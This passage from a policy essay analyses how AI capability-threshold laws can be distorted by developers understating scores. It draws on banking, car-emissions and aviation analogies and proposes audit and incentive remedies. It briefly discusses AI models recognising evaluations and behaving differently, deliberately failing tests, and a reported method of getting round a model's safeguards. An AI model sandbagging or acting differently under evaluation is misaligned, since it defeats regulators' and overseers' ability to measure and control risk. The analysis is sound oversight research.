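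The incentives also differ. A bank saves some capital with every small reduction in a risk estimate, so it can gain by understating the risk of almost all its loans. Under a capability threshold, a developer gains from a lower score only if its model would otherwise reach the threshold. The 22% to 29% gap therefore can't be used as a forecast for AI. Distortion might be rare across all models and still affect most of those near the threshold, where the score matters most.

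Relying on self-reported risk estimates seems easier in banking than in AI, for two reasons. A bank loses its own money when it misjudges a borrower, while much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people unconnected to the developer. German supervisors also had to approve each bank's model before it could affect capital, and banks had to check approved models every year. The banks' estimates were still too low. A law that simply accepted developers' scores would have weaker protections, though minimum duties and outside audits could narrow the difference.

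AI regulators do have one advantage over bank supervisors, who can't make the same loan again to see how often the borrower would default. A regulator with access to an AI model can repeat a capability test as often as it likes, with better tools and more attempts. After a model's release, researchers and customers will also keep finding out what it can do. If they regularly get much higher scores than the developer reported, the regulator will have evidence that the original testing was weak, without waiting for a catastrophe.

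## Separate tests run by governments

A regulator needs access to a model to repeat a capability test on it. Regulators in the United States and Britain mostly have to ask the developer for access, while the European Commission can demand it. None of the three has an official test whose score automatically triggers a legal duty. The evidence on how such a test would work therefore comes partly from theory and partly from the car industry, where legal compliance has depended on official tests for decades.

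### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't call for a similar test of biological or chemical capabilities.

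The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, makes the determination after consulting other officials. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian regulator.

The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. This limited release may come well before the public one.

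The order does not require developers to get a licence or approval, and Section 3 rules out reading it as authority for a "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer whose model the NSA has designated can decline to share the model and still release it without breaking the order.

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the designation itself isn't voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted him saying that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". He is right that the agency doesn't need the developer's consent to label a model, although it would usually need the developer's help to test one before release. For now the order attaches no duty to the label, but the label would matter much more if a later law or a government contract referred to it.

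If the hypothetical developer's model, which solved 62 of 100 tasks, crossed the NSA's threshold, the developer would receive a request for a month's access, which it could refuse. The developer would therefore have very little reason to weaken the model or hide what it can do.

The order leaves the agencies to decide the details of testing, such as whether developers should supply a model with its safeguards on or off, which tools the testers may use, and how much help the company's engineers must give. The time for testing is also short. OpenAI's own staff, who already knew the model, took 25 days to get from a first warning about GPT-6 Astra to a firm determination.

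### A framework that stayed private

The administration had finalised the framework by August 3 and planned to discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official who confirmed this gave no details of the framework's contents.

More than five weeks later, the White House still hadn't published the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* added that no one was required to release test results or name the participating companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted Astra. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies were by then facing a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework.

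Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large developers, the companies most affected by the framework, had received a preview, while open-source developers had largely been left out. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the framework.

In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still described the benchmark and the choice of trusted partners as internal government processes. It argued that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposed that federally funded research centres assess the models, because these centres don't depend on developers for money. The government would still make the final decision.

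The administration's AI task force later announced, on October 9, that developers must report security incidents involving their models. On December 3, officials met the companies that had signed a separate voluntary accord in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by January 31, 2027. These steps concern the companies' own controls and incident reports, so a developer can't learn from them how the NSA would score its model.

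The US also has a civilian testing body in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that CAISSI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had begun informally reporting to a White House office. Critics feared officials might alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

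When a government runs a separate test, the developer no longer controls the score, but the government has interests too. If it wants its companies to lead the world in AI, it may not welcome a result that delays them.

### Testing in the EU and Britain

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's information isn't enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation and demand access to the model through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks the same fines as one that breaks the Act's main duties.

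If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act doesn't tie these decisions to a score, and a provider doesn't have to wait for an official evaluation before releasing a model.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has no such powers and tests advanced models before release because developers let it. In September 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that AISI had tested Astra before release but hadn't received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported Anthropic's explanation that the model was available only to a set of US organisations.

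That month it also emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US officials had tested them, to make sure American systems were secure first. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request. By October 11 the administration had reportedly reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as giving companies more freedom to cooperate with Britain. AISI has far more money than its American counterpart, but a request from another country's government was enough to put its access to new models in doubt.

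| | US, Executive Order 14409 | European Commission | UK AI Security Institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who controls access before release | Developer | Commission can demand access to models the Act covers | Developer |
| Who does the elicitation | Government testers; the order doesn't specify the model version or tools | AI Office or experts it appoints | The institute, with whatever access the developer gives |
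| Who controls publication | Government; the benchmark is classified, and developers see assessments "as appropriate" | Commission, within confidentiality rules | The institute publishes some findings, within its arrangements with developers |
| Effect of an official result worse than the developer's | No duty under the order, though the government has other powers | Commission can require safeguards, restriction or withdrawal | None in law; the developer decides |

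### When official and company results conflict

Suppose the hypothetical model scores 58 on the developer's test and 66 on an official test of the same difficulty. The official score deserves more weight, because a high score is better evidence of a model's capability than a low one. If the official score were lower, it would be weak evidence that the developer had overestimated its model.

A regulator could therefore act on whichever score is higher, but this rule would catch more models near a threshold by chance. A model with a true success rate of 56% has about a 24% chance of scoring at least 60 on one set of 100 tasks. If it takes two equally hard, independent tests and only the higher score counts, the chance rises to about 42%. A regulator using this rule would need to decide whether such a result should trigger the full duty or only a third test.

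None of the three systems in the table has such a rule. The best-documented recent conflict between a developer and a government was over Anthropic's safeguards, not a capability score, and the government settled it using a power unrelated to testing.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI and several private organisations helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch. Nobody found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that unlocks a wide range of blocked cyber abilities. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the government used export-control law to forbid any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and to comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer.

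The government's letter didn't explain its concern in detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws, and it said that other public models could find them without the technique. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* quoted the company's warning that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

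Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on June 26. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic said the Commerce Department's testers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*.

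Most of this account comes from Anthropic, and the government may have had reasons it didn't disclose. Even so, taking part in official tests didn't protect the company from a later official decision. There was no agreed standard and no procedure for contesting the finding, so Anthropic had to negotiate while its best models were offline.

The episode also makes the executive order look less voluntary. Section 3 creates no licensing power, but section 5 leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact. A developer may worry that officials would use one of those powers if its model scored very high on the NSA's test. That worry would give the developer some reason to prefer a low score, and the risk would be harder to plan for than a fixed legal duty.

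### The case for secrecy and the case against

The usual argument for a secret test is that a company can't prepare for questions it hasn't seen. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, said that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, meaning they learn the test without gaining the general skill. Secrecy does less to stop a developer from making its model underperform across the whole test.

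Secrecy helps more against selective weakening. If a developer knew that the NSA tested only attacks on web applications, it could remove that skill and leave the model able to attack industrial equipment. Keeping cyber tests secret also has a security benefit. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that a public benchmark could help adversaries work out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

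Keeping the test secret first hurts developers that want to obey the law. A company that can't see the test can't tell whether its next model will cross the threshold, so it can't plan a release date or build the safeguards in time. If it thinks the result is wrong, it has nothing specific to challenge. It also can't check whether officials gave a competitor's model easier tasks or fewer attempts.

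Some companies may also learn more about a secret test than others. A large developer that submits ten models and learns each result will gradually work out where the threshold is, while a start-up with one model won't. And if testers run their questions on a developer's own servers, the developer may be able to read the questions afterwards.

Bank regulators have argued about the same problem. The Federal Reserve's stress tests estimate whether large banks would have enough capital in a severe recession, and officials have defended keeping the models secret. They argued that banks that knew a model underestimated the risk of a type of asset could buy more of it without fear of failing the test. Banks complained that they could do their best to prepare and still fail unexpectedly.

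Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analysed mathematically whether to keep bank stress tests secret. In their model, banks game the test if it is revealed to them, but secrecy can make them avoid investments that would benefit society because they are afraid of failing.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen in AI. Suppose a developer could add a feature that helps customers find flaws in their own software. The feature is worth 40 to the developer, and crossing the official threshold costs 100. If the developer can't see the test and thinks the feature has a 50% chance of pushing the model over, the expected cost is 50, so it leaves the feature out. Half the time, the model would have stayed under the threshold with the feature, and customers would have lost something useful needlessly. A developer that knew the test would have added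 the feature in those cases, but it could also have added dangerous abilities that the test missed.

The regulator can keep the test secret and make it easier. If that reduces the perceived chance of crossing the threshold to 30%, the expected cost falls to 30 and the developer adds the feature. But some models that should cross the threshold no longer do. Leitner and Williams find that an easier test can solve the problem of lost investment, but that some disclosure may still be better, for example if banks have a high appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls aren't very costly. The best policy may be to reveal the regulator's model in some cases and conceal it in others.

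In an earlier version of the paper, Leitner and Williams also show that complete secrecy is a mistake if the regulator can choose the passing standard and is sufficiently uncertain about the banks' characteristics. If failing a bank is costly for society, complete secrecy can also be a mistake when failure costs the bank itself either very much or very little. This is probably because a bank with a lot to lose gives up too many good investments, while secrecy doesn't deter a bank with little to lose.

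For AI, these conditions don't all favour disclosure. Regulators know little about what a given capability is worth to each developer, which favours some disclosure. But the AI equivalent of a capital shortfall is a dangerous model that escapes its safeguards, and the potential for extreme harm weakens one of the arguments for disclosure. The burden on the developer depends on the law. Under the executive order, it may be only a month of shared access, so keeping the benchmark secret probably discourages little useful work. A six-month delay triggered by the same secret benchmark could discourage a lot. This is all theoretical, and the paper doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

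Regulators can disclose part of a test. Until 2018 the Federal Reserve gave only a broad description of its stress-test models. Duke University's post about the research, *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), explains that from 2019 the Fed gave more information about certain equations and showed how its models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, without revealing the models completely. In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing the models for comment.

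Governments could model their capability tests on CAISSI's work with Scale AI. Their first joint benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions on chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale has described the fields it covers and reported results for roughly 30 models, which answered about 50% of questions correctly on average, with the best models at about 67%. Fenkell stressed that it was important to withhold the data. A government could likewise publish the skills its test covers, the threshold and the way to appeal, while keeping the tasks secret. That would answer most of the complaints about planning and fairness, although a developer still couldn't check a question it thought was faulty.

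### What happened to official car tests

European car regulators took the opposite approach, using a public test that hardly changed for about two decades. Until 2017, laboratories measured a car's official emissions with the New European Driving Cycle, a fixed sequence of speeds that the car followed on rollers for about 20 minutes. Governments specified the procedure, but manufacturers prepared the cars and paid the testing companies. The results determined whether a model met pollution limits. They also affected many drivers' taxes and, later, whether a manufacturer met its target for average carbon dioxide emissions.

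The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared the official carbon dioxide figures with records of drivers' actual fuel use. Real emissions from new cars were about 8% above the official figures in 2001 and about 40% above them by the mid-2010s. With those gaps, if the official average fell from 170 to 120 grams per kilometre over that period, a cut of 29%, real emissions would have fallen only from about 184 to 168 grams, or less than 9%.

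Much of this was legal. Manufacturers could test at a favourable temperature, with a fully charged battery and carefully chosen tyres, and could declare a figure up to 4% below the measured one. Some of the gap arose without any effort by manufacturers, because the test left out air conditioning and most fast driving. The individual changes were small, but manufacturers all faced the same test and had many years to find them.

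In September 2015, US authorities accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars with portable measuring equipment.

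The official laboratory accurately measured a car that behaved differently when it was being tested, so repeating the test would have given the same result. An AI model that recognises evaluations could mislead a government in the same way. If nobody had planned the deception, however, investigators might find no order or line of code that explained it.

The EU began requiring on-road tests for new car models in September 2017. At first, a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and regulators later tightened this allowance. Measurements since then have found that diesel cars approved under the new rules emit much lower levels of nitrogen oxides than earlier ones. The Volkswagen scandal also brought public pressure and lawsuits, so on-road testing may not be the only cause of the drop.

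Carbon dioxide is a useful comparison because the on-road test sets no limit for it. The EU instead introduced a longer and more realistic laboratory test. According to the same research organisation's analysis of German data, the gap between official and real figures fell to about 8% for cars registered in 2018 but widened again to about 14% by 2022. Part of that increase may have occurred because the EU had planned to calculate later targets from early results on the new test, which gave manufacturers a reason to report high figures at first. AI developers could have the same incentive if a regulator announced that it would set a threshold relative to current scores.

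Car makers also had little internal reason to keep the official figure accurate, because their engineers had their own measurements to use when designing engines. A separate capability test would have the same weakness if the developer relied on private results for its own decisions.

An AI regulator can replace its tasks much more easily than car regulators could replace a driving cycle. Using new tasks for every model would make the test harder to prepare for, but it would also make the scores harder to compare. If one model solved 55 of this year's tasks and its successor solved 61 of next year's, the regulator would have to work out whether the successor was more capable or the tasks were easier before it could fairly apply a threshold of 60.

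## Rules that make a shared score harder to distort

A regulator that relies on a developer's own score can still reduce how much the developer gains by lowering it, as bank regulators did with the output floor. AI regulators could also make it harder to report a low score without good evidence.

Six rules could make a shared score harder to distort. Current laws contain parts of some of them, but nobody appears to have measured how they affect capability scores. The best evidence comes from pollution control and aviation, where regulators have spent decades encouraging people to report their own mistakes.

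### Graded duties

In the illustrative model, a developer owes 200 as soon as its AI model scores 60. Suppose the law instead charges 5 for each point above 60. A developer then adds capability until the next point would earn it less than 5. A developer that prefers a score of 75 builds a model that scores 70 and pays 50, instead of stopping just under 60 to avoid owing 200.

The charge also affects developers that would have accepted the 200. A developer that prefers a score of 100 now builds a model that scores 95 and pays 175. If developers' preferred scores are spread evenly from 60 to 100, they give up about 6% less capability in total than before, but none gives up more than 5 points.

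The effect on honesty depends on the cost of hiding capability, c. The table uses the same value of c as the earlier calculations.

| Preferred capability | Cost of hiding (c) | Jump of 200 at 60 | Charge of 5 per point above 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | 4 | Builds 63, hides 3 | Builds 70, hides 1.25 |
| 75 | 0.25 | Builds 72, hides 12 | Builds 72, hides 12 |
| 100 | 4 | Builds 100, hides nothing | Builds 95, hides 1.25 |
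| 100 | 0.25 | Builds 92, hides 32 | Builds 95, hides 20 |

The charge reduces the largest understatement from 32 points to 20. But it gives a developer that would otherwise have reported honestly a reason to hide a little capability, and it has no effect on the developer that prefers 75 and can hide capability easily. Banks' capital requirements also rise gradually with estimated risk, and German banks still understated their risks.

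Graded duties lower the stakes near the threshold. If a model solves 62 tasks, lowering its score by 3 points would save its developer 10 instead of 200, so the developer has much less reason to rerun the test until it gets a lower score.

Real safeguards are hard to divide this finely. A developer can pay for more monitoring as its model's score rises, but it can't install part of a lock. Regulators could instead add duties in steps, such as one costing 50 at each of the scores 60, 70, 80 and 90. The developer that prefers 75 would then stop just under 70. Developers would have more thresholds to manipulate but would gain less at each one.

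Graded duties fail if danger rises sharply at a particular score. Suppose a model that scores 80 can help a novice complete the last step in making a weapon, and one that scores 79 can't. A charge of 5 for that extra point would be far too low. A legislature should require strong safeguards at a score of 80, even if some developers then distort their scores to avoid them.

### Two-stage triggers

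A two-stage rule uses compute or company size to determine which developers must test their models, then uses the test results to determine what safeguards they need. The EU already has a similar arrangement, because the AI Act uses compute to select models and the Code of Practice makes release depend on a risk assessment.

If the law requires a test and treats a missing result as a high score, developers no longer gain by not testing. Without this rule, the developer in the earlier example, which had a 50% chance of crossing a threshold, could avoid an expected cost of 100 by leaving its model untested. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that a law covering only models with dangerous properties would create "quite perverse incentives" for developers to avoid investigating those properties.

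Developers would still benefit from testing badly, since a low score would reduce their duties at the second stage. Some would also have to test large models that turn out to be harmless. Regulators could reduce this burden by requiring automated tests first, and slower studies only if the results are worrying.

A first stage based on training computation can miss dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024 that outperformed many of the most advanced models in coding and mathematics. They think its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for coverage under SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. Models of this kind also do better when they use more computation to work on an answer, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation.

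Training compute has become harder to count. By mid-2025, industry observers thought that training after the initial stage used 10% to 20% of training compute, up from about 1%. Training runs also often fail and restart. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations in a successful run and another 2 × 10²⁵ in a failed one, its model exceeds California's threshold only if both runs count. It is similarly unclear how to count compute for a model that keeps learning after release. Two states could count compute differently, and a developer could arrange its training to stay just below whichever limit applies.

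Regulators can reduce these gaps by using compute or company size as alternative triggers, so that a large developer must test even its small models. A small developer with an unusually efficient model could still avoid the testing requirement.

### Duties on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and regulate the whole company. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion (an illustrative figure) on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Once a company is covered, no single model's score can exempt it.

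A new company that spent $2 billion on research but had nothing to sell would fall under the sample law but be exempt from California's heaviest duties, which depend on revenue.

Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain models, combine them and give them new tools. Under a company-based law, the developer could report regularly on any major new capabilities it had found in the models it was training, storing or using, and on how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whether or not it called the result a new model.

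Two models that each fall below a biological threshold could still be dangerous together. For example, a developer might have a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. A company-based law could also cover risks that no capability score measures, such as staff sabotaging safety systems or the theft of research secrets that would help someone else build a dangerous model.

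A company might try to stay below $1 billion by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle this, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. Few companies build the most advanced models, so an attempt to split a company up would also be fairly obvious.

They take a different objection more seriously. If dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the leaders, a law aimed at the biggest spenders will miss those developers. They admit they have no very good answer, but suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

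A company-based trigger also doesn't determine which safeguards a particular model needs. If the law uses the developer's score to decide that, the developer again has an incentive to understate the score. The law could avoid this by regulating only the company's procedures, but then the company might face the same duties whether its latest model was harmless or extremely dangerous.

### Audits of elicitation

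Auditors can make understatement riskier by repeating some of a developer's tests, but they need to repeat the right ones. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a set of tests ordered by the severity of the danger each can detect. The highest level that any test reveals becomes the estimate, which can be too low but never too high.

If the tests detect danger at a constant rate r per point, the chance of noticing that a model is d points above a threshold is 1 − e^(−rd). The developer that prefers 75 and has a low hiding cost of 0.25 builds a model with a true capability of 72 but reports it as just under the threshold of 60. If r is 0.1, an audit has about a 70% chance of discovering that the model is over the threshold. With half as many tests between 60 and 72, r falls to 0.05 and the chance drops to 45%. Extra tests of abilities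 below 60 don't raise this chance.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current limit of AI capability and tests for more severe dangers. Their model is theoretical and doesn't cover audits or dishonest developers, but it suggests auditors should choose tests just above the legal threshold instead of repeating a representative sample of the developer's tests.

The penalty must be large enough to make up for the cases that auditors miss. If auditors randomly select one model in five and have a 70% chance of detecting an understatement in a selected model, the overall chance of detection is 14%. The developer in the example loses 22.5 if it hides capability and 112.5 if it honestly stops at 60, so it gains 90 by hiding. To deter it, a fixed penalty would have to exceed about 640, which is 90 divided by 0.14.

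If an understated score saved a developer $100 million by avoiding a delay, the penalty would have to exceed about $714 million to deter this. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low, but the EU's fines could come much closer for a large company. Auditing every model would reduce the necessary penalty to about $143 million, but would require far more auditors.

Large penalties are dangerous if auditors can't distinguish dishonesty from chance. Suppose a model's true success rate is 58%, and the developer and the auditor both test it honestly on separate sets of 100 tasks. The auditor's score has about a 9% chance of being at least 10 points higher than the developer's. With 400 tasks each, the chance falls to about 0.2%. Auditors should therefore investigate a large difference before penalising it, or run a much larger test.

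Auditors can also inspect how the developer tested its model. If the developer's staff gave the model the best tools for a public coding benchmark and much worse ones for a cyber threshold test, they would need a good explanation. Bank supervisors watch for the same kind of mismatch. Inspecting records is cheaper than repeating a laboratory study, and it can reveal poor elicitation even when the auditors are less skilled than the developer's staff.

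Stronger audits would also affect what developers build. If audits raised the cost of hiding capability from 0.25 to 4, the developer that prefers a capability of 75 would reduce its model's true capability from 72 to 63. The public would benefit only if those 9 points were more dangerous than useful.

Illinois will require independent audits of compliance, but the company being audited may still prefer a lenient auditor. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. Developers that opted in would get protection from certain lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition could improve the auditors' methods, but it could also reward the most lenient ones, and the proposal includes safeguards against this. Regulators could also assign auditors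 at random, though this would sometimes send one who doesn't know the developer's systems.

A model that deliberately fails tests could still fool the auditors as well as its developer.

### Protection for self-reported findings

A developer may discover that an earlier score was too low. If reporting the error brings a large fine, the developer's staff may decide to say nothing or stop looking for errors. A law could waive the fine for developers that report such errors promptly.

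Protecting developers from penalties for violations they report themselves works only if staying silent is risky. Suppose a developer finds that its model is over the threshold and should have triggered a duty costing 200. If it stays silent, there is a 14% chance that auditors will find out and it will owe both the duty and a penalty of 1,500, which makes the expected cost of silence 238. Reporting costs 1,700 without protection and 200 with it, so the developer reports only if it is protected. If the penalty were 300, the expected cost of silence would be only 70, and even full protection wouldn't persuade the developer to report.

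#### Environmental self-audits

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered protection of this kind since 1995. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) explains that firms feared their own environmental audits because employees could disclose the results and courts could demand them. But regulators couldn't easily do the audits themselves. For example, one company had to monitor 140,000 points at its Texas facilities for possible leaks.

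EPA fines take away what a firm gained by breaking the rules and add a penalty based on the seriousness of the violation. The agency waives the added penalty if the firm finds the violation through systematic audits, reports it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 days, cooperates and prevents a recurrence. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm don't qualify. A firm that finds a violation in some other way can get a 75% reduction in the added penalty.

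By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Pfaff and Sanchirico examined what firms had disclosed.

| Type of violation | Found through ordinary EPA enforcement | Disclosed under the self-audit policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting or record-keeping | 17.0% | 91.5% |
| Other, including emissions | 83.0% | 8.5% |

In one group of 600 violations, 511 were a telephone company's failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. A paperwork violation can still matter, for example if firefighters don't know what is stored in a building. But the fines the EPA would have imposed before any reduction were also lower for self-reported violations, which suggests that those violations were generally less serious.

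The comparison can't show how many of these violations firms would have disclosed without the policy. Some US states went further than the EPA, and there is some evidence that giving firms immunity from penalties increased disclosure. There is no similar evidence for state laws that let firms keep their audits secret. Studies conflict on whether inspections encourage firms to disclose violations.

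*Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* describes state protections that range from modest penalty reductions to complete immunity. Environmental groups objected that many of them let polluters escape punishment. An AI law could partly address this objection by dividing the fine as the EPA does. It could waive the punishment for an honest mistake but still require the safeguards and take away any profit from releasing the model without them.

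Developers might behave like the firms in the EPA data and report missing paperwork while keeping quiet about a dangerous capability. In earlier theoretical work, Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested reducing a firm's fine according to how much its own audit helped the regulator find the violation. An AI regulator could do the same when a developer's test records help auditors discover an understated score. Keeping good records would then be less risky, even for a developer that didn't volunteer what the records showed.

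#### Aviation safety reports

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that immunity wasn't enough. In 1975 it began offering pilots and air traffic controllers immunity from disciplinary action if they promptly reported unsafe conditions. According to *FAA History Lesson* (2008), the immunity didn't cover accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

The FAA's own reporting programme attracted few reports. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, attributes this partly to distrust of the FAA. Pilots and controllers believed that the agency had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study of near-collisions. In 1976 the FAA asked NASA, which had no power to discipline pilots or controllers, to collect the reports instead. NASA removed the names and passed on a reporter's identity only in cases involving an accident or a crime.

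NASA received 16,000 reports in less than three years, or more than 5,000 a year, when it had expected about 2,000 a year. The FAA and NASA versions both offered immunity with similar exceptions, so NASA's independence and its protection of reporters' names probably explain much of the difference in reporting. The major pilots' and controllers' organisations had also agreed to recommend the new system to their members.

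The protection made enforcement harder. The FAA's administrator complained that it had prevented 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency had completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have broken a rule. Eisenbraun cites a congressman's reply that about 28% of the blocked cases were blocked because the FAA had not checked with NASA in time.

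In 1979 the FAA narrowed the immunity to cover only the person who filed the report, instead of everyone involved in the incident. The FAA could still investigate and record a violation without imposing a penalty. Dyer says a person must now report within 10 days, must not have broken the rule deliberately and can use the protection only once every five years. Reports nevertheless grew to about 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*. Some of that growth presumably reflects more flying, but the broad immunity of 1976 clearly wasn't necessary to keep people reporting.

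Denmark's experience also suggests that confidentiality matters. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced its aviation authority to disclose the contents of its reports. Reports in 1998 fell to half the 1996 level, according to the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). In 2001 the country made reporting mandatory and confidential, and barred prosecutions based on the reports. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) records an increase of more than 75% in reports about flight operations. Because all three changes happened together, the increase can't show how much the bar on prosecutions contributed.

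An AI regulator could set up an independent body to receive reports from developers' employees as well as from companies. A tester might report that a model had solved tasks the official results listed as failures. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, since only a few people may have run a particular test. Employees may also have less personal reason to report than pilots, who are on the aircraft when something goes wrong.

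Protecting companies is also difficult because a developer that reports a high score may avoid a fine but still face a six-month delay. A pilot who reports a mistake, by contrast, usually avoids the main consequence of admitting it. Regulators could shorten the delay by reviewing self-reported findings quickly, but they shouldn't waive the safeguards that those findings show are necessary.

### Stated assumptions

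Barnett and Thiergart propose requiring developers to state and justify the assumptions behind a score, which would make a low score easier to challenge. Developers would publish their reasoning unless doing so would alert malicious people to a new threat.

Suppose a developer reports a score of 58 and assumes that more attempts wouldn't raise it much. A reviewer could ask for the scores after 12, 24 and 48 attempts. Scores of 57, 58 and 58 would support the assumption, while 50, 54 and 58 would suggest that the score was still rising when the developer stopped. The rule makes it harder for a developer to stop early and present the result as the model's limit.

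A standard list of assumptions would also help when companies use different tests. Even if a regulator can't compare the scores, it can compare how thoroughly each company searched for better tools and whether its tasks resemble a real attack. The list would also make it more obvious when a company had left out a difficult question.

If a developer uses an evaluation to predict the capabilities of its next model, Barnett and Thiergart would also require it to justify the forecast. It would have to show that it tracks everything likely to increase capability, including better data and training methods, and that its predictions are accurate. Developers may struggle to build a good record of predictions if only a few generations of models appear before one becomes dangerous.

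The proposal doesn't discourage evaluations that rest on weak assumptions. Developers should probably still run them, because they can reveal dangers, but shouldn't cite a low score as evidence that the model is safe.

The main difficulty is deciding what happens when the justification is inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart propose halting development in the case of high-risk systems. With that penalty, a strict reviewer might stop almost every advanced project, while a lenient one might accept the same boilerplate from every company.

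A regulator could instead add a safety margin for each poorly supported assumption. If the margin for weak elicitation were 10 points, a reported 58 would count as 68 and trigger the duty at 60. The developer could remove the margin by testing more thoroughly, so even a developer that wanted a low score would have a reason to produce better evidence. But the size of the margin would be partly arbitrary, and too small a margin would give developers another easy way to avoid a high score.

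### Making non-compliance unprofitable

Another approach is to design the rules so that only compliant developers expect to make money. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when this is possible. In its model, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence ties what the developer can earn to its test results, up to a fixed maximum.

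For example, suppose the fee is $10 million and a licence lets a developer earn $100 million if its AI model passes a test and nothing if it fails. If a non-compliant model has at most a 10% chance of passing, its developer can expect to earn no more than $10 million, which only covers the fee. A compliant developer with a 60% chance of passing can expect $60 million. The regulator doesn't have to know which developer is compliant, because only the compliant one has a reason to enter.

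A menu can separate all compliant developers from all non-compliant ones if and only if mixing non-compliant models never produces a compliant one, subject to a technical condition about cases exactly on the boundary.

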